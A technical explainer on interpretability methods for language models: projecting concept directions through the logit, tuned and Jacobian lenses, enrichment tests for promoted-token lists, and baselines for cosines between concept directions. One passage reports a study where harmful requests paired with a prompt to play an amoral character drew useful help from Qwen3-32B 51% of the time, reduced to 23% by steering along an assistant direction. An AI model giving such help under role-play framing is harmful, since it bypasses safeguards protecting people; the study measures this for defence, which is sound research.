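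### The same concept in different models

Directions for the same concept, such as "instant gratification", promote mostly different words in different models. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the top 20 words across models for their 1,036 concepts and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.028. Jaccard overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists together. Two lists of 20 with one word in common have an overlap of 1/39, or 0.026, so on average the models shared about one word in twenty.

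The overlap was 0.028 for lists that belonged to the same concept and 0.001 for lists that belonged to different concepts, or roughly one shared word in every 25 comparisons. Counting only English content words and merging different forms of the same word raised these figures to 0.055 and 0.004. Between 74% and 80% of concepts had more overlap than chance. The lists therefore carry information about the concept, but the overlap is so small that this would have been easy to miss without the baseline.

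Exact matching somewhat understates the agreement. For "instant gratification", Qwen's list contains "hurry" and "instantly", Llama's contains "fast", and Gemma's contains "cepat", Indonesian for "fast". Exact matching treats "fast" and "cepat" as unrelated. The promoted tokens also come in a different mix of writing systems for each model, although all three models processed the same stories, so a judge who reads only English might rate the same concept as readable in one model and unreadable in another.

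Other differences are harder to remove by translating the words. For "speculation", Gemma promotes "imagination" and "imagined", Qwen promotes "dreams", "ideas" and "desperate", and Llama promotes "capable", "certain" and "depending". Each list is defensible to someone who knows the label, but a judge without the label probably would not give all three the same name. Scherbakov and colleagues also found that a concept's word overlap had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how consistently the concept related to other concepts across models. One model's promoted words are therefore a poor standard for judging another model's list.

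### Testing a word set fixed in advance

Reading the top ten ignores almost all of the scores. A set test uses the whole distribution:

1. Before projecting the direction, write down the m tokens that the concept ought to promote, with their capitalised, inflected and spaced forms.
2. Project the direction and sort all V tokens in the vocabulary by score.
3. Go down the sorted list with a running total that starts at zero. Add 1/m at each token in the set and subtract 1/(V − m) at every other token.
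4. Record the point at which the total is furthest from zero. This is the enrichment score.

Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens and the set contains two of them. If those two rank first and third, the running total rises to 0.5, drops to 0.375, then rises to its peak, giving an enrichment score of 0.875. If they rank fourth and eighth, the total never gets further than 0.375 from zero.

Geneticists use this test on lists of genes. In 2024, interpretability researchers applied it to sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2, using sets such as past-tense verbs and common first names. One feature scored highly for boys' names, but it also promoted titles such as "Mr" and seemed to be more about gender than names. So a high score shows that the words in a set rank high on the list, but a different set might describe the direction better.

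The simplest formulas for turning an enrichment score into a probability treat tokens as independent, but related tokens tend to have similar rows in W_U. If "tears" scores highly, "Tears" and "crying" probably will too. A set of 30 sad words may then behave like a handful of independent ones, and the formula will give a probability that is much too small. Computing the same score for baseline directions avoids this problem because their scores are affected by the same correlated rows. If only 10 of 1,000 baseline directions score at least as high as the concept direction, the chance of such a result under that baseline is about 1%.

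### Scoring coherence automatically

A newer approach needs no word set and measures whether the promoted tokens resemble one another. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) scored sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on three criteria: how similar the top ten tokens are in spelling, how similar their embeddings are, and how strongly the scores concentrate on a few of the top 100 tokens. A feature passes only if it meets all three criteria.

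Averaged over layers, about 24% of the features passed in the smaller Gemma model and 26% in the larger. These percentages depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two thirds of the way up the model, so half of that layer's features automatically pass any single criterion.

To check the scores, they then had Llama-3-70B judge 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features at each of eight layers per model, without being shown which had passed. Its judgments agreed with the scores at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

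Liu and Deng also removed features while the models processed text. Removing a passing feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For failing features of matched size, active at the same position, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13. So a feature with a coherent list usually had an effect on the output that later layers did not cancel.

But a coherent list can still have the wrong label, so for a concept direction somebody still has to compare the theme of the list with the label. One passing feature in Gemma promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "eks", and another promotes "your" in several languages. The spelling criterion favours lists like these. It would penalise "mour, grief, tears, lonely, crying", which is a better list for a concept direction because the words have little in common except their meaning.

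The pass rate also varies widely with depth. In the Gemma models it is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the end, whereas in Llama it starts near zero and exceeds 50% at the last layer. A baseline therefore has to come from the same layer as the direction. Most features fail in the middle of a model, so an unreadable list there is weak evidence against a label. *Query Lens* reports coherent token lists for features that the logit lens leaves unreadable, by also considering which inputs activate a feature and how later layers respond to it.

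## Why directions from middle layers need a corrected projection

The logit lens multiplies a concept direction by W_U, but the model applies W_U only to the output of its last layer. Most concept directions come from earlier layers, such as the emotion vectors for Claude, which come from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Projecting them directly makes sense only if the model represents a concept along the same direction in its middle layers as in its last. If it doesn't, the projection can produce meaningless tokens even when the direction is labelled correctly.

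### How a good direction can give a meaningless list

The logit lens measures only the direct effect of a direction and leaves out what the later layers do with it. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this amounts to treating the later layers as the identity, an operation that returns its input unchanged.

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional stream and its middle layers represent sorrow by the direction v = (0, 0, 1). A later layer adds 1.5 times the third entry to the first, then sets the third to zero, so v becomes (1.5, 0, 0) by the end of the model.

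| Token | Row of W_U | Score of v | Score of (1.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tears | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| party | (−2, 0, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| the | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (0, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Under the logit lens, the direction for sorrow promotes "Tuesday". Its actual effect on the output is to promote "tears" and suppress "party".

A corrected lens first multiplies v by a matrix M that stands in for the later layers:

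s = W_U (M v)

For the logit lens, M is the identity matrix I. The tuned lens uses a trained matrix A, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) uses a matrix J of averaged derivatives. The formulas here omit the gain in the final normalisation because the choice about how to handle it is the same for all three lenses.

### Evidence that the coordinates change

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the residual stream (how its entries vary together) differs more between layers that are further apart. They also found that the logit lens favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

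In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to detect and name concept vectors added to its stream. They then added vectors at layer 28 of 42 and measured how the stream changed at layer 41. The change had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the added vector, so the layers in between did more than rescale it. A fitted matrix plus a constant shift predicted the change much better, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 on concepts left out of the fitting.

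They then added vectors directly at layer 41. With the predicted change, the model reported steering with a probability of 0.50, about the same as with the original injection. The original concept vector gave 0.33, hardly more than the 0.31 from random noise of the same length. So the same vector can have a strong effect at layer 28 and almost none at layer 41, which should not happen if both layers used the same coordinates.

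For "anger", they also projected the vector onto the vocabulary before and after applying the fitted map:

| Token | Original vector | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −1.7 | +95.8 |
| "detect" | −7.3 | +23.2 |
| "No" | 0.0 | −155.9 |

After the map is applied, the vector promotes the words the model uses to report that it has noticed something. The change is striking, but the model was trained to give exactly these reports. The fitted map also adds the same constant shift for every concept, so some of the change is not specific to anger. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa switched off the extra training, a similar map predicted the change with a cosine of 0.79. This result is more relevant to ordinary models because it shows that the layers were already transforming the vectors roughly linearly, as a corrected lens requires.

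### The tuned lens

To build the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b, so that applying the usual output steps to Ah + b gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the full model. The training minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and less biased than the logit lens.

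The vector b drops out for a concept direction. A direction is a difference between two states, and b is the same for both:

(A h₁ + b) − (A h₂ + b) = A (h₁ − h₂) = A v

If b were included by mistake and v were short, b would dominate the result, and all 171 emotion vectors would promote nearly the same words.

A more serious weakness of the tuned lens is that A can use anything in the middle layers that helps to predict the output, whether or not the model uses it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic describe this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens. When the model has to work out an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead. For example, a model completing "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" has to identify Mars first, but training a lens to match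 the output rewards turning a representation of Mars into "red". The researchers found the tuned lens less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps.

The same problem could affect concept directions. If passages about desperate people are often followed by words about money, A may map the "desperate" vector to those words even if adding the vector doesn't make the model more likely to produce them.

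### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens replaces the trained matrix with a measurement of how changes at a middle layer affect the last one. For a given layer ℓ, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its pretraining text.
2. Pick a position t in a prompt and a position t′ that is the same or later. Compute the Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each entry of the final stream at t′ per unit of a tiny change in each entry of the layer-ℓ stream at t.
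3. Average these matrices over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts. The result is J.
4. For a concept direction v from layer ℓ, compute s = W_U (J v) and sort the tokens by score.

For Gemma 2 27B, J would be a 4,608 × 4,608 matrix for each layer, with about 21 million entries. Once somebody has computed J for a layer, projecting a new direction takes as little compute as with the logit lens.

The matrix W_U J has one row per token, called that token's J-lens vector. The score for "tears" is the dot product of v with the J-lens vector for "tears". Mapping v forward to the last layer therefore gives the same scores as mapping the rows of W_U back to layer ℓ and taking their dot products with v there.

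In a single prompt, the Jacobian combines the model's general tendency to say a word with how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over prompts separates the two. Averaging over later positions matters because a concept can influence words that come much later. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been implanted in it, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model named lightning only when it reached the part of its answer describing the thought it had detected. A lens that considered only the next token could miss a tendency like this, although the researchers report that their main results also hold for a version that leaves out later positions.

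In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens's readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way up the model, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In earlier layers they are noisy, and in later layers they mostly reflect the token the model is about to produce. The emotion vectors from two-thirds of the way up fall well inside this range. The logit lens is also less bad there than in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as quite useful in practice, and it agrees closely with the J-lens in the last several layers.

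### What averaging favours

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. In Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, the length of Jv is written as a product of three factors for a direction v of length 1:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final stream. The second, ρ_τ, measures how steady the effect is across later positions, and the third, ρ_c, measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ factors range from 0 to 1.

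The third factor can make the J-lens miss a direction that matters. In the example with "Tuesday" and "tears", suppose the later layer adds 1.5 times the third entry in half of all contexts and subtracts the same amount in the other half, perhaps because those contexts contain a denial that anyone is sad. The average effect is then zero, so the J-lens gives the direction no words, even though the direction strongly affects the words in every context.

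Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors in four open models. The directions the J-lens ranks highest had larger, steadier and more consistent effects than random ones. They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences that let them adjust each factor separately. The lens mostly ranked the hidden variables in the order the theory predicts.

The standard J-lens suits emotions and topics, which tend to persist over a passage and probably have similar effects in most contexts. It is less suited to grammatical properties, which change from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of variants that emphasise fast-changing information.

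### A direction that only the J-lens made readable

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) provide the clearest comparison of the two lenses on a concept direction, in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They extracted the "Assistant Axis" separately in 31 languages, at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, about halfway through the model. This axis is the difference between the model's mean activations when it answers as an ordinary assistant and when it plays characters such as a shaman, a hacker or a genie.

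The logit lens gave no interpretable tokens in any of the 31 languages. For English, the promoted tokens included "-pill", the Dutch word for "to make" and a Russian word for "if". For the same direction, the J-lens promoted "recommendations", "Activities", "assistance", "additional" and "related". Its top ten tokens included "assistance" for 21 of the 31 languages and "support" for 17.

The suppressed tokens are harder to interpret. Many are Chinese words meaning "eternal" or "forever". For Tamil they include "fantasy", "dreamscape" and "myth", which suit role-playing. But the German "Erotische" appears for 28 of the 31 languages, and the most promoted token for Chinese is "erotik", which is unexpected for a helpful assistant.

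The directions resemble one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.74 between the English direction and the others, so the 31 lists are not independent successes. Yoo and colleagues also don't show what the J-lens gives for random directions or shuffled labels. That comparison is especially important with a corrected lens, because if J amplifies a few directions far more than the rest, it will map many different inputs to similar outputs. Some words, possibly including "Erotische", will then appear on many lists regardless of the label.

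Steering along the direction changes how the model responds, even though the direction looks like noise through the logit lens. The researchers tested harmful requests in nine languages, each combined with a prompt telling the model to play an amoral character. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the requests. With strong steering towards the assistant end of the direction, this fell to 23%.

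### How much of the direction the words describe

Even when the J-lens gives sensible words, they may account for only a small part of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors by recording the stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights. The sum typically captured only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.25 between the sum and the concept vector.

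But this small part had most of the effect on what the model named. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then tried to swap it for another by editing the stream. Swapping along the part that the words describe put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping along the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they also blocked later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-lens directions, the second rate fell from 5% to zero.

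The word list can therefore show fairly well what a direction makes the model say, even though it leaves out about 93% of the direction. The omitted part has little to do with naming the concept, but it may still affect how well the direction detects the concept in text or steers behaviour that does not depend on naming it.

### A mismatch that remains at the last layer

Correcting for the later layers does not remove every mismatch between concept directions and W_U. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, compared the two in 17 open models. They began with the matrix

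Σ = average of γγᵀ over tokens

where γ is a token's row of W_U. (They also add a small constant to keep the calculation stable.) The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … and each has an eigenvalue λ. For a direction v of length 1,

average squared token score = λ₁(v·u₁)² + λ₂(v·u₂)² + …

A direction along an eigenvector changes many logits a lot if λ is large and hardly changes them if λ is small.

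Acharya and colleagues extracted 27 concept directions per model as differences in means over word pairs, such as different forms of the same verb. In all 17 models, these directions lay disproportionately in the low-λ part of the space. Random directions also do this to some extent, because most dimensions have a small λ. On the paper's measure, where more negative means further into the low-λ part, the concept directions averaged −0.28 and random ones about −0.20. Comparing concept directions with matched random ones is fairer and gives a more modest result, with the concept directions further into the low-λ part in 13 of the 17 models.

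Building directions for the same concepts directly from W_U, by subtracting one word's row from the other's in each pair, gave the opposite result. In the four models tested, these directions lay towards the high-λ part (+0.07), while differences between random pairs of tokens did not (−0.10). So the direction that best separates a pair of words at the output is quite different from the one that separates the model's internal states when it processes those words.

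This matters for word lists because components with high λ influence the scores far more. Suppose 90% of a direction's squared length lies where λ is 1 and 10% where λ is 100. The first part contributes 0.9 to the average squared score and the second contributes 10. A tenth of the direction's squared length then supplies more than nine-tenths of the average squared score, so if that part is noise, the word list will be mostly noise.

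Acharya and colleagues took their main set of directions from the last layer, where the J-lens and the logit lens give the same ranking, so the J-lens cannot fix this mismatch. The mismatch seems to appear early, since the measure is close to zero for the input embeddings, −0.17 after the first layer and about −0.30 in the middle of the model. However, Acharya and colleagues studied mostly single-word concepts and leave open whether abstract concepts such as honesty behave the same way.

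### Newer versions, and a failure on GPT-2

Two newer versions compute J differently. Both are meant to improve readouts of whole activations, and no one has yet tested either systematically on concept directions.

The R-lens (Blank and colleagues, *R-lens*, 2026) addresses the noise in early layers. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through every layer, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens simplifies some of the steps, for example by treating the scale in each normalisation as a constant and replacing the curved functions in the feedforward components with straight lines. The result is no longer an exact derivative, but it is often easier to read. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens gave it only at layer 14.

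Blank and colleagues also removed the direction for the intermediate word on 30 such questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This suggests that the clearer readouts in early layers reflect something the model uses. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models they tested, and its advantage grew with model size.

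The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, October 2026) is motivated by the very noisy derivatives that some positions contribute. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The lens also includes the changes from the R-lens and filters out spurious tokens at the end. The result is one matrix per layer, so the formula W_U (J v) still applies. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either of the other two lenses.

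Discarding poor readouts and filtering tokens is reasonable when exploring what a model represents. When checking a direction's label, however, part of the token list's tidiness comes from the lens and the filter. A clean list is evidence for the label only if random directions put through the same lens and filter produce less tidy lists.

The advantage of the J-lens over the logit lens may also depend on the model. An informal replication on GPT-2 compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, its median rank was 220, against 221 for the logit lens. The replication first computed J from only 30 text sequences, compared with the original 1,000, but repeating the small-model test with 150 made no real difference. The J-lens also did worse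 at predicting the next few tokens, which is closer to its purpose.

This replication also shows that a lens can get a misleadingly good score by always listing common tokens, which are often correct. After the replication's author set most entries of J to zero, the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it had produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

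A developer tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, reports the opposite result for a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of test prompts from the original work. On misspelled words, it scored 0.78 against 0.43 on a measure that rewards making the right word readable earlier and at more layers. The other test used GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens first worked. It also scored how each lens ranked the next token, which favours a lens that reads the stream as if it were already the output. The J-lens probably helps more in larger and newer models, but it makes sense to try both lenses on a small model.

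### What a corrected lens still assumes

The J-lens assumes that a direction's effect is proportional to its size. A derivative describes the effect of very small changes, but researchers often steer with vectors that are a large fraction of the residual stream's length. At that strength, later layers may respond in ways that J does not predict. The J-lens list still describes the direction's average effect at low strength, but it may be a bad forecast of the steered model's output.

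Like the logit lens, the J-lens can only produce single tokens. When Yoo and colleagues broke their Chinese direction down into J-lens vectors, the first two were for "mitig" and "interven", word fragments that a reader has to complete. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to words and phrases of several tokens, but the standard lens doesn't include them.

Finally, J describes an average context. The "anger" vector promoted "Yes" and "detect" because the model had learned to answer questions about injected thoughts and had just been asked one. In a story, the same vector would presumably promote different words. A researcher could compute J from transcripts of programming tasks a model is failing, instead of from general text, to see what a "desperate" direction does in that context. How much this would change the list of promoted words is unclear. Ostrow and colleagues fitted their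 lenses to the open models with a single dataset, and say they don't know how much the choice of dataset matters.

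## What a cosine between two concept directions measures

The second quick check needs no vocabulary. It compares two concept directions u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Its square is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. At a cosine of 0.3, that share is 9%. Whether 0.3 is high depends on the cosines between directions for unrelated concepts.

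### What random directions give

The cosine between two random directions u and v in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Rotating the coordinates so that u points along the first axis changes no angles. If v has length 1, the cosine is then the first entry of v, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and so averages zero. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this argument for vectors of 384 numbers, where the standard deviation is 0.051. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, it is 0.016.

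Researchers often use this value as their baseline. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares text and image directions for the same concept, and counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, or about 0.03. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the corresponding remark is that a cosine of 0.05 already exceeds three standard deviations. (This is true for 4,096 dimensions. For 2,560, the smallest size in that study, 0.05 is about 2.5 standard deviations.)

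### Why this baseline is too easy

Vectors from a real model do not spread evenly over all the available dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the vectors the layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream lay mostly within 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between the contributions of adjacent layers on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the value for random directions. Random vectors would have the same standard deviation in a space of about 940 dimensions.

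Concept directions are far more crowded than that. One way to express the crowding is the effective number of modes. Take K directions and make a K × K table of their cosines, including the cosine of 1 that each direction has with itself. Then

m = K² / (sum of all the squared cosines in the table)

If all the directions are identical, m is 1. If they are all at right angles, m is K. Rearranging the formula gives the average squared cosine between different directions:

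average cos² = (K/m − 1) / (K − 1)

This is close to 1/m when K is much larger than m.

Scherbakov and colleagues report 10.3 effective modes for their 1,036 directions in Qwen3-8B. The root-mean-square cosine between two of these directions is therefore about √(1/10.3) = 0.31, roughly twenty times the value for random directions. The same number of random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have about 827 effective modes. Four modes account for half of the reported directions' total squared length, but 46 are needed to account for 90%, so the directions do not fit into ten dimensions.

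The same thing happens with quite different concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses directions for 500 words, such as "bread", "justice" and "orchids", in Gemma 3 27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. The directions come from the same kind of "Tell me about" prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used. Their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.281, compared with 0.014 for random directions. The cosines average only 0.032 because large positive and large negative values cancel, not because the directions are nearly independent. By the formula above, the 500 directions have only about 12 effective modes.

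A threshold of 2/√d is therefore a very weak test. If the cosines among the 1,036 directions are roughly normally distributed around zero, about 92% of pairs exceed it in absolute value. Passing it shows only that two directions are not random relative to each other, which was already very likely.

In the Gemma directions, the largest shared mode carries 18.4% of the variance and seems to run from facts and concrete things to uncertainty and abstractions. The directions for two concrete nouns will therefore tend to have a positive cosine, even if the nouns are otherwise unrelated.

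A fairer baseline is the set of cosines between a direction and all the other concept directions at the same layer. For "warmth vs coldness", the median cosine with the other 1,035 directions is 0.163, so a cosine of 0.16 with, say, "punctuality" would be ordinary, even though it is ten times the random value. The useful number is a cosine's rank among the rest. This baseline depends on which concepts are in the set, since a set full of near-synonyms would make a real relation look unremarkable.

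A third baseline, between the other two in difficulty, uses directions computed from shuffled labels. These directions are noise, but the noise is larger along the dimensions in which the activations vary most. If the activations vary equally along 100 dimensions and hardly at all along the rest, two such directions will have a typical cosine of 0.1, however many dimensions the residual stream has.

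### Cosines that the construction forces

Some cosines follow from how a researcher built the directions and would be the same for any model. The simplest case is swapping the two sides of a contrast. "Honest minus deceptive" is "deceptive minus honest" multiplied by −1, so their cosine is exactly −1. This result is not evidence that the model represents honesty and deception as opposites.

Subtracting a common mean has a similar effect, though a less obvious one. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean over all K emotions from each emotion's average, so their K vectors add up to zero. (Removing the neutral components afterwards doesn't change this.) Expanding the squared length of the sum gives

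0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = Σ ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different vectors. Suppose every vector has length L. The first sum is then KL², and the second is K(K − 1)L² times the average cosine. So

average cosine = −1 / (K − 1)

With two concepts, the cosine must be −1 however similar they are, so a researcher who extracted only "happy" and "blissful" by this method would get exactly opposite directions. With three concepts, the average cosine is −0.5, or 120 degrees, and *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* uses that angle as a reference value for groups of three. Random vectors would give the wrong reference, 90 degrees, even after rescaling to the observed lengths. The average is −0.2 with six emotions and a negligible −0.006 with 171.

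Subtracting the mean also makes every cosine depend on the mix of concepts in the set, even when the set is large. Scherbakov and colleagues give this as a reason to contrast each concept with a named opposite instead. They argue that a vector for "calm", measured against the mean of many emotions, most of them negative, will largely point along the general axis from negative to positive.

A toy calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose each emotion has a valence part, +1 or −1 along a common axis, and a specific part of length 1 at right angles to everything else. Three quarters of the emotions are negative. The mean valence is then −0.5, and subtracting it moves the positive emotions to +1.5 and the negative ones to −0.5. In a large set, the specific parts nearly cancel in the mean, and the cosines become:

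| Pair | Before subtracting the mean | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive emotions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Two negative emotions | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One of each | −0.50 | −0.37 |

In this example, the first and second rows differ only in how many emotions of each kind the researcher included. A finding that positive emotions cluster tightly and negative ones loosely could therefore come entirely from the researcher's list of emotions.

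Leaving the mean in causes a different problem. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, with the specific parts at right angles to each other and to the shared one. If the shared part is r times as long as the specific part, every pair has the cosine

r² / (1 + r²)

Suppose two concept directions share one part and each also has a separate part of its own, with all three parts at right angles to each other. The cosine between the directions is 0.5 if the shared part is as long as each separate part, and 0.9 if it is three times as long. For example, if a researcher finds emotion directions by comparing stories about each emotion with encyclopedia text, all the directions will include the general difference between stories and encyclopedias, so "happy" and "sad" could easily come out as similar.

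The shared part can be much longer than the specific part when the vectors are whole activations, with nothing subtracted. *Lost in State Space* (2026) fed ten sentences on unrelated topics (cats, quantum mechanics, pizza) to a Mamba model, which is not a transformer. The model's final internal states had an average cosine of 0.9999 with one another, which in the formula corresponds to a shared part 100 times as long as the specific one. The average cosine was 0.453 when each vector was instead the average of the model's outputs over a sentence.

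The part that two directions share can also be pure noise. If both are computed by subtracting the mean activation of the same neutral texts, they share whatever is peculiar to that sample. If all the sets of texts are the same size and there is no real difference between any of the texts, the expected cosine is about 0.5. Using separate neutral texts for each direction avoids this.

Researchers sometimes try to make directions more distinct by removing from each one the part that lies along the others. With two directions, this reverses the sign of their cosine. If u and v have length 1 and cosine c, then u − cv and v − cu have cosine −c. Two similar concepts with a cosine of 0.8 therefore end up at −0.8 and look like strong opposites.

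### Noise from a limited number of texts

Suppose a direction from n texts on each side is the true direction plus noise, and the squared length of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Two directions extracted from separate texts then have an expected cosine of about

ρ = 1 / (1 + k/n)

where k measures how noisy the texts are compared with the strength of the concept. This cosine between independent extractions is the split-half reliability, so called because one usually gets it by dividing the texts into two halves.

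The results from Scherbakov and colleagues mostly fit this formula. They found cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 with 8 stories per side, which implies a k between 9 and 12.5. With those values of k, the formula gives 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, the same range they found. For the two halves of their full set, with 500 stories each, the formula predicts about 0.98, but they found 0.994 or higher.

The halves probably gave a better result because they kept matched stories together. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote each story and its opposite from the same setup, with the same characters, so much of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the smaller samples, they drew the two sides independently. Fitting the formula to the matched halves gives a k of about 2.5 to 3. With that k, the formula predicts 0.988 to 0.990 for quarters of the set, which again matches what they found. By this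 estimate, matching improves the result about as much as collecting four times as many stories.

Noise matters for comparisons between concepts because it pulls cosines towards zero. If the noise in the two directions is independent,

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

With 8 unmatched stories per side, two identical concepts would have a measured cosine of only about 0.43, and a true cosine of 0.8 would be measured as 0.34, so a low cosine from a small sample is weak evidence that two concepts are distinct. Dividing the measured cosine by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions, corrects for this on average, but the corrected value is very uncertain when the reliabilities are low.

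Reliability can differ a lot between directions in the same study. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its directions, but between 0.45 and 0.84 for the image directions for emotions and spatial relations in two of the three models. A split-half cosine of 0.45 implies a reliability of about 0.62 for the whole set of images, which is twice as large as each half. With that reliability, the expected cosine between the image and text directions for an emotion would be at most about 0.79, even if the two directions were really the same.

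When two concept directions have a high cosine, their labels may describe a single direction. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for "warmth vs coldness" and "empathy vs indifference" have a cosine of 0.943, an angle of 19 degrees. Directions computed from two halves of the data for a single concept typically differ by only about 6 degrees, so these are probably two different directions. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this for all 1,036 concepts. They computed each cosine between concepts using different halves of the data, so that shared noise could not inflate it. Every concept's distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

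Split-half reliability measures only the variation that comes from which texts were sampled, so it doesn't detect a flaw that all the texts share. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from one language model's stories with directions for the same concepts from another model's stories, the median cosine was about 0.87. Two research groups that each report a reliability of 0.99 may therefore find directions for the same concept with a cosine of only 0.87 or lower between them, and 0.87 is the better standard for comparing directions across datasets.

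### Comparing directions from different layers

The change of coordinates between layers also affects cosines. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared each steering direction with its versions at other layers. In all four models, the cosine fell from about 0.5 for versions two layers apart to nearly the level expected for random directions at eight layers apart. The exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, whose cosine stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 even at 14 to 16 layers apart.

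A low cosine between directions from different layers gives little information about the concepts, because even a single concept's vectors can be nearly at right angles across layers. That study therefore computes the cosine between two concepts within each layer and then averages the cosines. Averaging each concept's vectors over layers first would mix those nearly perpendicular vectors.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* argues instead that directions at different depths are comparable because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Some of its cosines between layers are indeed high, from 0.49 to 0.82 for three directions in Gemma 3 12B, which would be hard to explain by chance. The low values are ambiguous. In another comparison, the directions from several sets of questions had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but the direction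 from a set of hard reasoning problems agreed with none of them. That direction came from layer 3, so either the questions or the layer could explain the disagreement.

### Dominant dimensions and the choice of scale

Even within one layer, a cosine depends on the scale of each dimension. Suppose two vectors are at right angles, and we add one dimension in which each has a positive entry twice the length of the original vector. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) describes such "rogue" dimensions as a main reason why random pairs of activations often look similar. In the speech model it examined, the average cosine of 1,000 random pairs was 0.46.

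This seems to affect differences in means less. Scherbakov and colleagues calculated the effective number of coordinates contributing to each of their directions, and the median was in the hundreds. A particular pair is easy to check by recomputing the cosine without the few largest dimensions.

Cosines can reflect how common a word is as well as what it means. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports that in BERT, an older model, cosines for frequent words were lower than human judgements of similarity would suggest, even after controlling for words with several meanings.

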